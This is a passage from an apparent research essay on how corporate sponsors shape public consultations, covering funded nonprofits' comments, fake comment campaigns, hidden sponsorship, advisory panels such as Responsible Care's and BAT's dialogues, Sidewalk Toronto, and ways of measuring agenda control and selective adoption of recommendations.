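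Comments by a company and a nonprofit it had recently funded were more alike than would otherwise be expected, by 4.7% of a standard deviation. When the researchers compared each pair with itself over time, similarity rose by 6.1% of a standard deviation after a grant. Both differences are small, and if grants had no effect, chance would produce one at least as large as the second about 8% of the time. Grants made after the comments were less strongly linked to similarity, as expected if grants influence comments, but when the researchers tested earlier and later grants together, neither link was generally distinguishable from zero. The timing of grants is therefore much stronger evidence that they affect whether a nonprofit comments than that they affect what it says.

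Similar words can also carry opposite messages, so the team scored how negative each comment was. They found that grants made no difference to how closely a nonprofit's tone matched its donor's. They conclude that funded nonprofits were not systematically arguing against their donors in the same vocabulary, but the result is also no evidence that the nonprofits' tone moved toward the donors'.

After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began calling the evidence "unclear". Comparing what the same group said on the same subject before and after the money matters most, but this is one case, and people noticed it because it looked bad, so it may not be typical.

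In the study, when a company's recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the comments was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment than it would otherwise have been. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often in these cases, but the effect was much smaller across all agencies. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results.

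These results show that the companies got the agency's attention, and the researchers firmly claim only that. They compared comments with the agency's discussion because the legal text of a rule is too unlike a comment for the method to work. But an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. The lobbying figures also only partly address a rival explanation. A company that cares a lot about a rule will write a fuller comment and also encourage its grantees to write, and the fuller comment alone might explain the longer reply.

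Companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what the companies spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of this was probably ordinary charity. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

### Comments from people who never wrote them

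Sponsors can also pay to fake public support. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal "net neutrality" rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received a record of more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of which the New York Attorney General later concluded were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021). Broadband for America, a group funded by the broadband industry, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake*, these made up nearly 40% of all the comments.

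The campaign hired marketing firms known as lead generators, which were supposed to attract real people with gift cards and prize draws. According to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), nearly all of the firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses". Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this, although the campaign had ignored warning signs. A sponsor can corrupt a consultation's record without intending to, by paying contractors for each supporter they deliver and not checking their work.

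It is less clear that the fake comments changed the FCC's decision. Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments* reports that the organisers wanted to give the chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests he already intended it. The fakes did make the record useless as a guide to public opinion. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports that another 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old college student. The student wanted to keep the rules and had no corporate sponsor, so even proof of mass fabrication doesn't show that a company was behind it.

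Recent cases have raised the question of whether AI now writes such comments. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules to cut pollution from gas appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times story republished by Government Technology. The regulator's board rejected the rules by seven to five. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) noted that when staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written them. Legal Planet also described a coordinated campaign by the rules' opponents, including the gas utility SoCalGas, but that does not establish who paid for the comments.

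It is also unclear whether AI wrote them. CiviClick's chief executive told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine reported similar allegations about comments to the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator. Residents there disowned messages sent in their names, and Canary Media was again unsure whether AI was involved. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal rule on retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). None of these reports establishes how the comments were written. If AI tools become the usual method, investigators will lose their easiest clue, thousands of identically worded comments, and will have to rely on asking the named senders.

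### Supporters who did not know who was paying

A sponsor can also recruit real organisations without naming itself. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that in January 2026 OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media merged two rival California ballot measures on children and AI. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety organisations to endorse its policies. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, summarising the San Francisco Standard's findings, reported that OpenAI paid for the whole coalition, but that neither the coalition's website nor its messages to these organisations mentioned the company. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out. Wilkins' *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly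 Been Funding* added that at least two groups withdrew their support.

The sponsor's name was nonetheless on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), an official California filing from January 2026, gives the coalition's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The company also supported the measure openly, and OpenAI (2026) claimed leadership on it in a letter to the governor that August. An organisation that read only the email would not have found the funder, though a researcher could have done so in minutes by looking up the filing. Some boards that joined the flibanserin campaign were in much the same position.

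The withdrawals show that the funder's identity mattered to those groups, not that the policies were bad for children. Some groups might have backed the same text if OpenAI had signed the invitation, but the coalition denied all of them the chance to decide that for themselves. Lawmakers who saw the list of supporters could easily have mistaken it for independent agreement.

### Do agencies favour business?

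Hidden sponsorship matters more if agencies favour business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared the changes between draft and final rules with what commenters had asked for, using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. The effect was stronger when business submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found such a bias.

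Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee (2015) found something similar at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews draft rules and meets interested groups. Across more than 1,500 rules, a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had.

The usual explanation for business influence on rules is that business comments are better argued. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have read comments for the government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that an agency has to consider the substance of comments but has no legal duty to count them. A trade association can send cost data and engineering reports, while most citizens can send only an opinion. In a study of three rules, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (2005) found that agencies were more likely to adopt suggestions from more sophisticated comments, which supports this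 explanation. The outcome may still be unfair, because writing such a comment costs money. But an agency that follows the better argument is doing its job, and a researcher who counts only wins and losses will record it as biased.

Researchers who study business bias usually count nonprofits separately from business. But Bertrand and colleagues found that almost 13% of the nonprofit comments in their data came from groups with a recent grant from a company that had commented on the same rule. If some of those groups were helping their donors, these researchers have counted some business influence as independent support.

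### Who had access to the drafting of AI rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can meet those duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. These companies also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while civil society groups had mostly written comments and large online meetings.

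The industry's case for this access rests partly on the law. Under the Act, the EU's AI Office may invite all providers of such models to take part in drawing up the codes, and civil society, academics and others may support the process. Providers also have to carry out the measures, and they know better than outsiders which tests are feasible. This matters because a code that none of them could follow would protect nobody. Even so, a drafter who hears a practical objection only from the companies may be unable to tell whether it is true.

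Birhane and colleagues, citing a published commentary, write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Anyone can compare the public drafts to see what changed, but not whose argument caused the change. Meta refused to sign the final version, so the code cannot have given every company what it wanted.

Turnout can favour insiders even when no sponsor arranges it. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes a comparison of government consultations on AI by two of the university's researchers. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, most of them from academics, firms and policy specialists. The US notice contained 52 highly technical sub-questions, and Colombia released its draft two days before the consultation began. Questions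 and deadlines like these will keep most citizens away, whether or not a company helped set them.

Birhane and colleagues applied their list of 27 capture mechanisms to 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances. Two team members read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also affected the result. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that researchers had shared among themselves, but in 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

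The 249 instances are therefore those that reporters wrote about and two readers agreed to call capture mechanisms. The team says it did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Several of the mechanisms, such as lobbying and sponsoring events, are also common where regulators are doing their job well. The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but a high count does not mean an agency is captured.

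### Four measures and their false alarms

| Measure | What raises suspicion | Typical false alarm | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | A nonprofit's comment is unusually close to its funder's | Both quote the draft rule or use the vocabulary of the same profession | Compare the nonprofit with its own earlier comments |
| Clustering of submissions | Thousands of near-identical comments arrive together | A union or charity gave its real members a template | Ask a random sample of the named senders |
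| Funding overlap | Several supporters of one position have the same donor | Big companies fund many nonprofits in their field | See whether the grant came just before a change of position |
| Meeting counts | One side meets officials far more often | Only that side has to comply, or only it can afford the staff | Compare drafts from before and after the meetings |

Two of these warning signs can appear together for a single innocent reason. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for affordable housing. The next year both objected to a proposed mortgage rule, arguing that large down payments would keep people from buying homes. Their comments were similar and the funding overlapped, but a housing charity would know without a bank's prompting that poor families struggle to afford a down payment. Bertrand and colleagues, who use the case as an illustration,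 say they do not mean to accuse either party of deception.

Funding overlap is also too common to mean much by itself. For every five comments that companies submit on the most economically important rules, agencies receive three from nonprofits with a financial tie to a commenting company. About half of those ties involve a recent grant.

Published comment totals have been unreliable, so the comments themselves are a better starting point for finding clusters. Until September 2026, a person uploading a file to Regulations.gov could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and saw its count rise from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grant rules when the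 true number was about 164,000.

Meeting counts have the opposite weakness, since they may be accurate but not very informative. A log typically gives only the date and the names of attendees, so a meeting at which officials refused all of a company's requests counts the same as one at which they conceded.

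## Who decides what the public is asked?

Every comment in a regulatory file responds to a draft that the agency wrote. Whoever picks the subject of a consultation influences the answers, and the answers alone won't reveal that influence. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied political power in one American city by looking at who got their way in open disputes. A year later the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also exercise power by confining decisions to "safe" issues, so that some conflicts never come up for decision. Stone (2006), in a commentary on their article, credits them with a wider view of how people play politics.

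Whoever controls a consultation's agenda can keep issues off it, a form of power that Bachrach and Baratz described. Their critics objected that nobody can observe an issue that never came up. This is a serious problem when studying a whole city, but a single consultation leaves more traces. The missing subject may turn up in letters from people who refused to attend, in an earlier draft of the programme or in the sponsor's planning papers.

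An airport consulting its neighbours about night flights could narrow the discussion by asking how to make the flights quieter, which assumes that there will be some. It could offer three timetables, none of them with a ban. Its briefing could give the average noise over 24 hours, which is accurate but hides the landing that wakes people at three in the morning. It could hold the meetings after signing contracts with the airlines. It could also leave these choices to a friendly steering group, the small body that oversees a consultation's design. Organisers can also narrow a discussion by writing the statements that participants vote on, or by hiring a firm that presents misleading material.

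Sponsors have a reasonable argument for narrow questions. If 200 residents rank three timetables, an airport learns which one to adopt, whereas 200 opinions about aviation would give it little to act on. A narrow agenda is a weak warning sign by itself. It is a stronger one when the agenda leaves out something that participants want to discuss, that the sponsor has the power to change, and that the sponsor stands to lose from discussing.

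### The chemical industry's panels

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a safety programme called Responsible Care, and companies began to convene community advisory panels, where local people regularly meet a plant's managers. Lynn and Chess (1994), in *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry*, put the number of panels at more than 200 and described their purpose as repairing lost trust. They warned that the panels might become "vehicles of persuasion" and leave health and safety unchanged.

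A company can influence what a panel discusses by choosing who sits on it. *Community Advisory Panels* (Burton, 1999), an article for a newsletter critical of corporate public relations, reports advice that Ben Woodhouse, a former Dow Chemical vice president, gave to mining companies. Woodhouse suggested starting with three or four local people who held moderate views and wanted the company to succeed. They would recruit the other members, including some from both extremes, and the moderate members would keep the others from "getting too radical on you". Woodhouse denied that this was greenwash, and said that the panel belonged to the people who had built it. Stephen Lester, a scientist at an organisation that helps communities near toxic waste, told Burton that one or two residents could be outvoted on such panels, but that he had also seen panels on waste clean-ups work well.

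Lynn and colleagues (2000), in *Chemical industry's community advisory panels*, surveyed community members and company representatives on panels across the United States, which by then had more than 300. Business organisations were well represented, but environmental groups, community organisations and health professionals had few seats. Members from the groups with few seats were the most likely to think that a panel's main functions included influencing the plant's health, safety and environmental performance. The panels increased trust and alerted companies to local concerns, but had less effect on environmental performance. Plants that were already willing to change may also have been more willing to invite environmentalists, so it is unclear whether including more of them would have brought more change.

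Peter Sandman, a consultant who had helped persuade the trade association to adopt Responsible Care, advised companies in *Working with Community Advisory Panels* (1995) to let panels set their own agendas and not to exclude critics. Sandman thought a credible, independent panel was worth more to a company than another mouthpiece. He also observed that former troublemakers who joined a panel learned about the industry's problems and soon began to sound like its apologists. He called this "outrage reduction" and distinguished it from co-optation. If he was right, a panel could choose every topic itself and still drift toward the sponsor's view.

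An electronics factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, came close to following Sandman's advice. According to *Appendix 1*, a set of case studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the factory's owner, Lucent Technologies, picked the first members from people who had answered an open invitation in local newspapers. After that, the group chose its own members and issues, though its charter excluded trade secrets, personnel matters and legal questions. One member asked for information just to test whether the company would provide it, and it did. With the group's help, the factory reduced its use of water and treatment chemicals. Two environmental activists who had feared manipulation or a "dog-and-pony show" said they had found neither.

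The EPA was promoting this kind of engagement, so its cases are probably better than average. Lucent also had an unusual incentive, because it wanted to join an EPA scheme that offered more flexible regulation in return for better environmental results and public involvement. An EPA official recalled that the company needed considerable pressure before it understood what involvement meant.

Rohm and Haas, a chemical company with a plant in Bristol, Pennsylvania, kept more control. Its managers chose the first members of their panel, who later elected their successors. Members drew up the agenda with the company's public affairs manager, and they discussed a proposed waste incinerator and the clean-up of a landfill, both contentious subjects. The company was open about not wanting the community to determine its priorities. No environmental group had a seat because, the public affairs manager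 said, there was none in the immediate area.

### When advice comes too late

The industry's trade association also had a national panel of about 15 unpaid outsiders, including academics, environmentalists and community organisers. It met over 49 weekends between 1989 and 2001, when the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, disbanded it. In a parting statement, the panel wrote that its members had put a number of items on the agenda themselves, and it took some credit for persuading the industry to accept outside checks on its safety management (American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel, 2001). But it complained that in its last years the council had given it selected information and had not made effective use of its views on important changes. It advised its successors to insist on a say in the questions and to get involved before the council had committed itself.

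Partridge (2001), a panel member, recalled in *My Seven Years as a Corporate Token* that over time the panel saw fewer proposals and more settled policy. Presenters handed out reports that the association had published weeks or months earlier, so members could not read them before the discussion. Meetings fell from four a year to three, and from three days to two. The panel learned of the association's new name and slogan only after the association had chosen them. When Partridge asked a council vice president about its policy on global warming, the official promised that the subject would come up at that night's meeting. It did not, and a follow-up email went unanswered.

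Partridge wrote after the council had closed a panel he valued, and he admits he was speculating when he suggested that the council was waiting for the result of the 2000 presidential election. But he also praised the facilitators' independence, the hours of discussion without industry staff present and the executives who had started Responsible Care, which makes his complaints more believable. The council said it was restructuring its public dialogue and recruiting a new group that would deal directly with its president. A trade association is also entitled to change its advisers. The weakness in this case was timing, which is easy to miss because the agendas included important subjects. To notice it, an outsider would also have needed to know when the council made each decision.

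### British American Tobacco's dialogues

In 2001, while governments were negotiating a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control, British American Tobacco (BAT) began a series of "stakeholder" meetings to gather views for its first social report. In Britain two facilitators, one a former Bishop of Durham, chose whom to invite, with help from a consultancy. According to 3BL Media's *Reticent stakeholders frustrate BAT efforts*, participants were free to set the agenda. BAT also maintained in its report that local interest had led the agenda in each country.

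Burton and Rowell (2002), in *British American Tobacco's Socially Responsible Smoke Screen*, found evidence in the company's own publications that it chose topics for consultation before meeting participants. A diagram from BAT's Sri Lankan subsidiary included a step to "select and prioritize issues and scope" before the first meeting, but the version in BAT's global report omitted that step. The company had chosen six core topics for all its subsidiaries, including under-age smoking, responsible marketing and "sensible" regulation. These were almost the same as the priorities in the voluntary proposals it had sent to the World Health Organization. The Sri Lankan subsidiary also classified possible participants as sympathetic, neutral or hostile and rated how flexible their views were. On its chart, sympathetic and neutral participants substantially outnumbered hostile ones.

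Burton and Rowell were writing for the same campaigning newsletter that published Burton's earlier article, but the diagrams are BAT's own. The diagrams do not prove that BAT stopped anyone from raising other subjects. Its invitations promised that people could raise any issue and would receive a written reply. Some participants in Malaysia asked the company to consider eventually ending all cigarette marketing, even to adults, and some in Argentina asked it to stop making toxic cigarettes within ten years. BAT replied that the Malaysian request went beyond its current targets and that tobacco was a legal product. Participants could suggest that BAT give up its main business, but the company was unlikely to agree.

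Many critics refused to attend, which changed the mix of views more than the list of topics did. British American Tobacco (BAT) invited 167 people and organisations to the first British sessions, and 34 came. Business ethics specialists received 19% of the invitations and made up 38% of those who attended. Four of the 24 invited medical organisations came, as did two of the 19 governments and political parties. Clive Bates, who ran the British campaign group Action on Smoking and Health, declined his invitation, telling the company that successful health measures reduced its business. In its *Company Response* to a report by campaigners, BAT said it was disappointed that they refused to meet the company and preferred to "shout from the sidelines".

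3BL Media's *BAT finds stakeholders more prepared to talk* reported that turnout rose in the second round, to 82 of 145 invitees. The firm that BAT paid to verify its report said that inclusivity had improved significantly. But none of the 15 public health and tobacco control groups that BAT invited took part. BAT pointed out that almost all tobacco control advocates in Russia had spoken to it, as had some in Australia, Germany and Hungary. Looking only at total turnout would have missed that the people most likely to raise awkward questions in Britain were still absent.

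Outsiders could not check what participants had raised. The BMJ reported in November 2001 that the London meeting's rules barred participants from disclosing the discussions, and that neither the invitation list nor a report of the meeting was available. The former bishop conceded that the process was not yet transparent. Confidentiality may have helped nervous participants speak freely, since BAT said that some people had declined because they did not want to be seen talking to a tobacco company, but an anonymous list of the topics raised would have protected them just as well.

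BAT's internal files, made public through American lawsuits, show what its managers wanted from dialogue. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Access to Policy Élites* (Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues, 2011) examines 764 documents from 1998 to 2000, the years just before the meetings. In 1998 the company's chairman, Martin Broughton, wrote that it needed to regain a reputation for trustworthiness to "gain the access and influence that we need externally". The British government was planning to ban tobacco advertising, and the health secretary refused when Broughton asked for a meeting in January 2000.

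Broughton had better luck three months later with the prime minister. BAT had drawn up 20 proposals for cooperation, called Partnership for Change, including a summit on under-age smoking, research on lower-risk cigarettes and a review of the voluntary code on marketing. Broughton mentioned them at the end of a letter to the prime minister about lower tobacco taxes. The prime minister rejected the arguments on tax but replied that health officials would be "very happy" to discuss the proposals. Adrian Payne, a BAT manager, then met an official and recorded that the theme, risk communication and "safer" cigarettes, had been "prearranged at my suggestion". BAT had lost the argument over advertising but was now talking to the health department about a subject it had suggested.

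BAT got little beyond the meetings. Fooks and colleagues found that British tobacco policy stayed largely contrary to the industry's interests, and they think controlling the agenda works less well on officials who are well informed and have a clear policy of their own. The files concern private lobbying and contain only the company's side, so they are better evidence of why BAT valued dialogue than of what happened in the public meetings that followed.

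### Sidewalk Toronto

In October 2017, Waterfront Toronto chose Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, to plan a neighbourhood on a 12-acre site called Quayside. Waterfront Toronto is a public agency that three levels of government created to redevelop the city's lakeshore. Sidewalk Labs committed US$50 million to the planning stage, which included public meetings, design workshops and a residents' panel. By the company's count, more than 21,000 Torontonians had taken part by June 2019, when it published a plan of more than 1,500 pages.

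Participants could comment on many topics, including timber buildings, street design, affordable housing and the use of sensors to collect data in public places. But the agency had already chosen its partner, so the meetings were about what Sidewalk should build. Some residents wanted to discuss whether it should build anything, and in early 2019 they founded the Block Sidewalk campaign. The published plan also went beyond Quayside's 12 acres, proposing a special district of about 190 acres on the grounds that some of the new systems would work only on a larger scale.

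Two advisers resigned in October 2018, giving reasons that other people could check against the plans. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk, left because the company would not guarantee that other firms would strip identifying details from data as they collected it. Sidewalk had accepted that rule for itself but argued that an independent data trust should decide what to require of others. Saadia Muzaffar, a technology entrepreneur, left Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel and accused the agency of apathy about the public's loss of trust.

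Waterfront Toronto could refuse the plan and used this as leverage. Its chairman publicly called the larger district premature. In October 2019 Sidewalk agreed to return to the 12 acres, drop its data trust and let the agency lead further consultation. The company withdrew in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty in the pandemic. It is hard to say how much the 21,000 participants helped narrow the plan, because the campaign, critical press coverage and the agency's own doubts also put pressure on Sidewalk to narrow it.

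### Resignations at the Food Standards Agency

The UK Food Standards Agency planned a £500,000 public dialogue on genetically modified (GM) food in 2009 and 2010. Although the sponsor was a public body, two members left the steering group over what they saw as bias toward the GM industry. One of them, Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, resigned in May 2010. The Ecologist's *FSA accused of running PR exercise for GM industry* reported her complaints that biotech lobby groups had too much influence and that the dialogue would ignore GM animal feed and labelling. GeneWatch also objected that one short-listed contractor did "reputation management" for the industry, according to a statement in GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010).

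The group's vice-chairman, Brian Wynne, an academic expert on public engagement, also resigned days later. In Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010), Wynne rejected the agency's claim to be neutral and said that its chairman had called the public "anti-science" at a meeting with the group. Food Safety News' *UK Food Standards Agency on Hot Seat Over GMOs* (2010) repeated The Observer's finding that an industry body representing firms such as Bayer and Monsanto had inserted key sentences in favour of GM into an agency report on the market and GM regulation. The emails do not show that the industry wrote anything for the dialogue itself, but they made the agency's claim to be neutral harder to accept.

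The agency denied that the pro-GM lobby had hijacked the group. It told Fruitnet that 11 members remained and that it was "business as usual". Ministers ended the project that September.

### Measuring agenda control

The share of agenda items that participants proposed means little without the number of proposals that the sponsor refused. Suppose, as an invented example, that a panel discusses 40 items in a year and its members proposed ten of them, a share of 25%. If they had proposed 30 in all, the company refused two thirds of their requests. At a second panel, members propose only two of the 40 items and the company accepts both, so the share is 5% even without any refusals. A low share may also reflect boredom, since Sandman thought that the usual problem with panels was keeping up interest and attendance. Neither figure can be worked out for the national chemical panel, which didn't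 say how many items its members had proposed or how many the association had declined, or for BAT, which published no minutes.

Counting the topics that a sponsor rules out can reward secrecy. Lucent's group chose its own issues, while BAT had selected six in advance. Yet BAT looks more open on a simple count, because its invitations excluded nothing and Lucent's charter listed its exclusions. Participants can challenge a published exclusion. The count should therefore include subjects that participants asked for and did not get, even if the sponsor never formally excluded them.

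It is easier to establish whether participants could reject the whole project, because this is usually clear from the question or the list of options. In Toronto, anyone could see from the dates that the partner had been chosen before the meetings. But there may be an innocent reason for leaving out a "no" option. An elected government may have already settled the matter, or the consultation may concern a detail of something that participants accept. Even when participants can say no, their answer may have little effect, as BAT's replies in Malaysia and Argentina suggest. The useful evidence is a statement made beforehand of what the sponsor will do if most participants reject the plan.

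It matters who wrote the briefing and who checked it. In Lynn's survey, most community members thought access to independent technical experts made a panel more effective, and most company representatives did not. Sponsors often have the only detailed data, so a briefing written by the company is not necessarily biased. An outside reviewer may not be a safeguard if the sponsor chose them. The national panel advised its successors to invite speakers from other organisations so that the industry was not their only source on its own activities. Outsiders can check the list of speakers for this, and can also check whether the briefing includes the strongest fact against the sponsor's plan.

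Resignations are informative when people give reasons, because leaving means losing influence over the process, but they can still mislead. Wallace led a group that opposed GM food, and an agency could expect such a member to be unhappy with almost any dialogue that involved industry. Wynne's resignation is stronger evidence because he objected to how the agency was running the process, before it had produced a result. A lack of resignations proves even less. BAT's fiercest critics in Britain could not resign because they had never joined, and the chemical industry's national panel stayed together until the council dissolved it.

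### What independent steering groups have achieved

Research on advisory bodies gives no reason to trust a consultation just because it has a steering group. *Citizen Advisory Committees and Environmental Policy* (Lynn and Busenberg, 1995) reviewed 14 studies and found that committees' influence on policy varied from case to case. *Public participation and the environment* (Chess and Purcell, 1999), a wider review, found that the form of participation (public meeting, workshop or committee) did not determine its success.

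The powers a group holds seem to matter more, though the evidence is a handful of cases. The Food Standards Agency's steering group could recommend a contractor, but the agency's board and ministers had the final say, so members who distrusted the process could do little except resign publicly. The national chemical panel had independent facilitators and time to meet on its own, but the association decided what information it saw and when. Lucent's group controlled its membership and topics and contributed to measurable changes in water use, although the company made the final decisions. Waterfront Toronto was the only one of the four that could say no to the company, and it obtained the largest change, a cut in the plan from about 190 acres to 12.

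Topics that participants add have a mixed record. The industry acted on the national panel's pressure for outside checks, which fitted a programme it had already adopted. The panel's concern about lobbying, which touched on the association's main work, had much less effect. Partridge recalled that the panel raised lobbying every year, and the members still complained in their parting statement that the industry's advocacy was too often at odds with Responsible Care.

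## Which public input does the sponsor act on?

The chemical industry responded to its national panel on safety checks but hardly on lobbying. This looks like selective uptake, in which a sponsor favors input it can adopt without giving up much. What it would have to give up may be money, a market or the freedom to decide something alone. Selective uptake can follow a consultation that was fair in every other respect, because the sponsor chooses what to adopt after the consultation ends.

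A company can truthfully say "we adopted most of the recommendations" and still hide how selective it was, because the count treats them all equally. Suppose an airport's neighbours make 40 recommendations about noise. Twenty-five would cost the airport little, such as a clearer noise map or a telephone line for complaints, and 15 would cost it a lot, such as fewer landings after 11 p.m. If the airport adopts 20 of the cheap ones and one of the costly ones, it can announce that it adopted 21 of 40, or 52.5%.

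Comparing the adoption rates of cheap and costly recommendations is more informative:

selectivity = (cheap ones adopted ÷ all cheap ones) − (costly ones adopted ÷ all costly ones)

For the airport this is 20/25 − 1/15, or 80% − 7%, a gap of about 73 percentage points. A gap of zero means that cost made no difference to the airport's choices. But an airport that rejected all 40 recommendations would also have a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the overall rate.

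### What Spanish councils adopted

Public bodies with no shareholders also favour cheap proposals. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied 39 consultations that local councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid held between 2007 and 2011. Some were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum, and others were strategic plans, standing advisory councils or one-off exercises. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each, 611 in all.

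For *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, 2016), fieldworkers found the list of proposals in final reports, minutes or spreadsheets. They then searched council records, news coverage and participants' blogs, and interviewed 181 people, usually starting with the official who had run the consultation and going on to opposition politicians and residents' groups. The team did not count a council's promise to act as adoption without evidence that it had acted. They dropped 40 proposals whose fate they could not establish reliably, which left 571.

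Councils carried out 36% of the proposals in full, about 32% in part or in altered form, and the rest not at all. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a proposal affected its chances of being carried out when the other features stayed the same.

| Feature of the proposal | Chance of full adoption | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 49% | 21% |
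| High cost | 24% | 44% |
| In line with existing policy | 42% | 24% |
| A challenge to existing policy | 26% | 40% |
| Strong support from both politicians and officials | 46% | 20% |
| Strong support from only one of them, or neither | 17% | 50% |

The selectivity formula gives a gap of 25 points between low-cost and high-cost proposals. A gap of that size in a company's consultation would be weak evidence of capture, because a council with a limited budget can produce it too. The comparison is imperfect, since a council that refuses an expensive proposal saves money it could spend on other services, while a company may be protecting its profits.

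Internal support was the strongest predictor but one of the hardest to measure. Interviewees were recalling events from three to seven years earlier, and officials may have remembered supporting whatever their council eventually did. The researchers relied mostly on interviewees to say whether a proposal challenged existing policy. They had exact costs for only 258 proposals, so they sorted proposals into four cost bands and used a statistical estimate for the 91 they could not sort. Leaving those 91 out did not change the results.

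Font and colleagues think their overall adoption rate may be too high, because badly run consultations leave few records and local officials supplied much of the information. They also think councils would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals even if nobody had asked for them.

### One convention, several adoption rates

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate shows how much an adoption rate depends on who calculates it. Its 150 members, drawn by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020. According to CESE, the state advisory council that organised the convention, they were to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) reports that President Emmanuel Macron had promised from the start to send the most fully developed proposals "sans filtre" (unfiltered)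 to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation.

The members delivered 149 proposals. Natura Sciences reported that Macron rejected three and promised to pass on the other 146 unfiltered. By March 2021 the government counted 75 as implemented and 71 as under way, according to *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021), a Radio France Internationale report. By its own count, then, the government was acting on all 146 proposals that Macron had not rejected.

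*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), an independent tally, found that the state had implemented 20% of the recommendations and a further 51% in modified form. The implementation rate therefore ranges from 20% to 98%, depending on the counting rule.

| What counts as adopted | Whose count | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented without modification | Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% |
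| The same, with half a point for each modified proposal | Calculated from their figures | About 46% |
| Implemented | The government | 50% |
| Implemented, with or without modification | Averchenkova and colleagues | 71% |
| Implemented or under way | The government | 98% |

The government counted 50% of the measures as finished, and four years later the figure was 20% in the independent tally. The share should have risen over that time unless later decisions reversed some measures, so the drop probably reflects a stricter definition of "finished".

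The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021) also records how experts who had advised the convention graded the government's response. Their grades included "partly implemented", "very partly implemented", "substituted" and "not verifiable", but "implemented" itself covered very different outcomes. The members had wanted to ban advertising leaflets from letterboxes. The experts graded this part of their advertising proposals as implemented, although the government's bill provided only for a three-year trial in towns that volunteered, where leaflets would go only to households that asked for them.

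*Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the network of environmental groups Réseau Action Climat, disputed the government's count of implemented measures. It listed 12 that the government considered partly or fully implemented but had left out of the 2021 budget bill. One was support for compostable packaging. The convention had wanted help for plastics factories to change what they made, but the government pointed to €80 million in its recovery plan to help towns handle organic waste.

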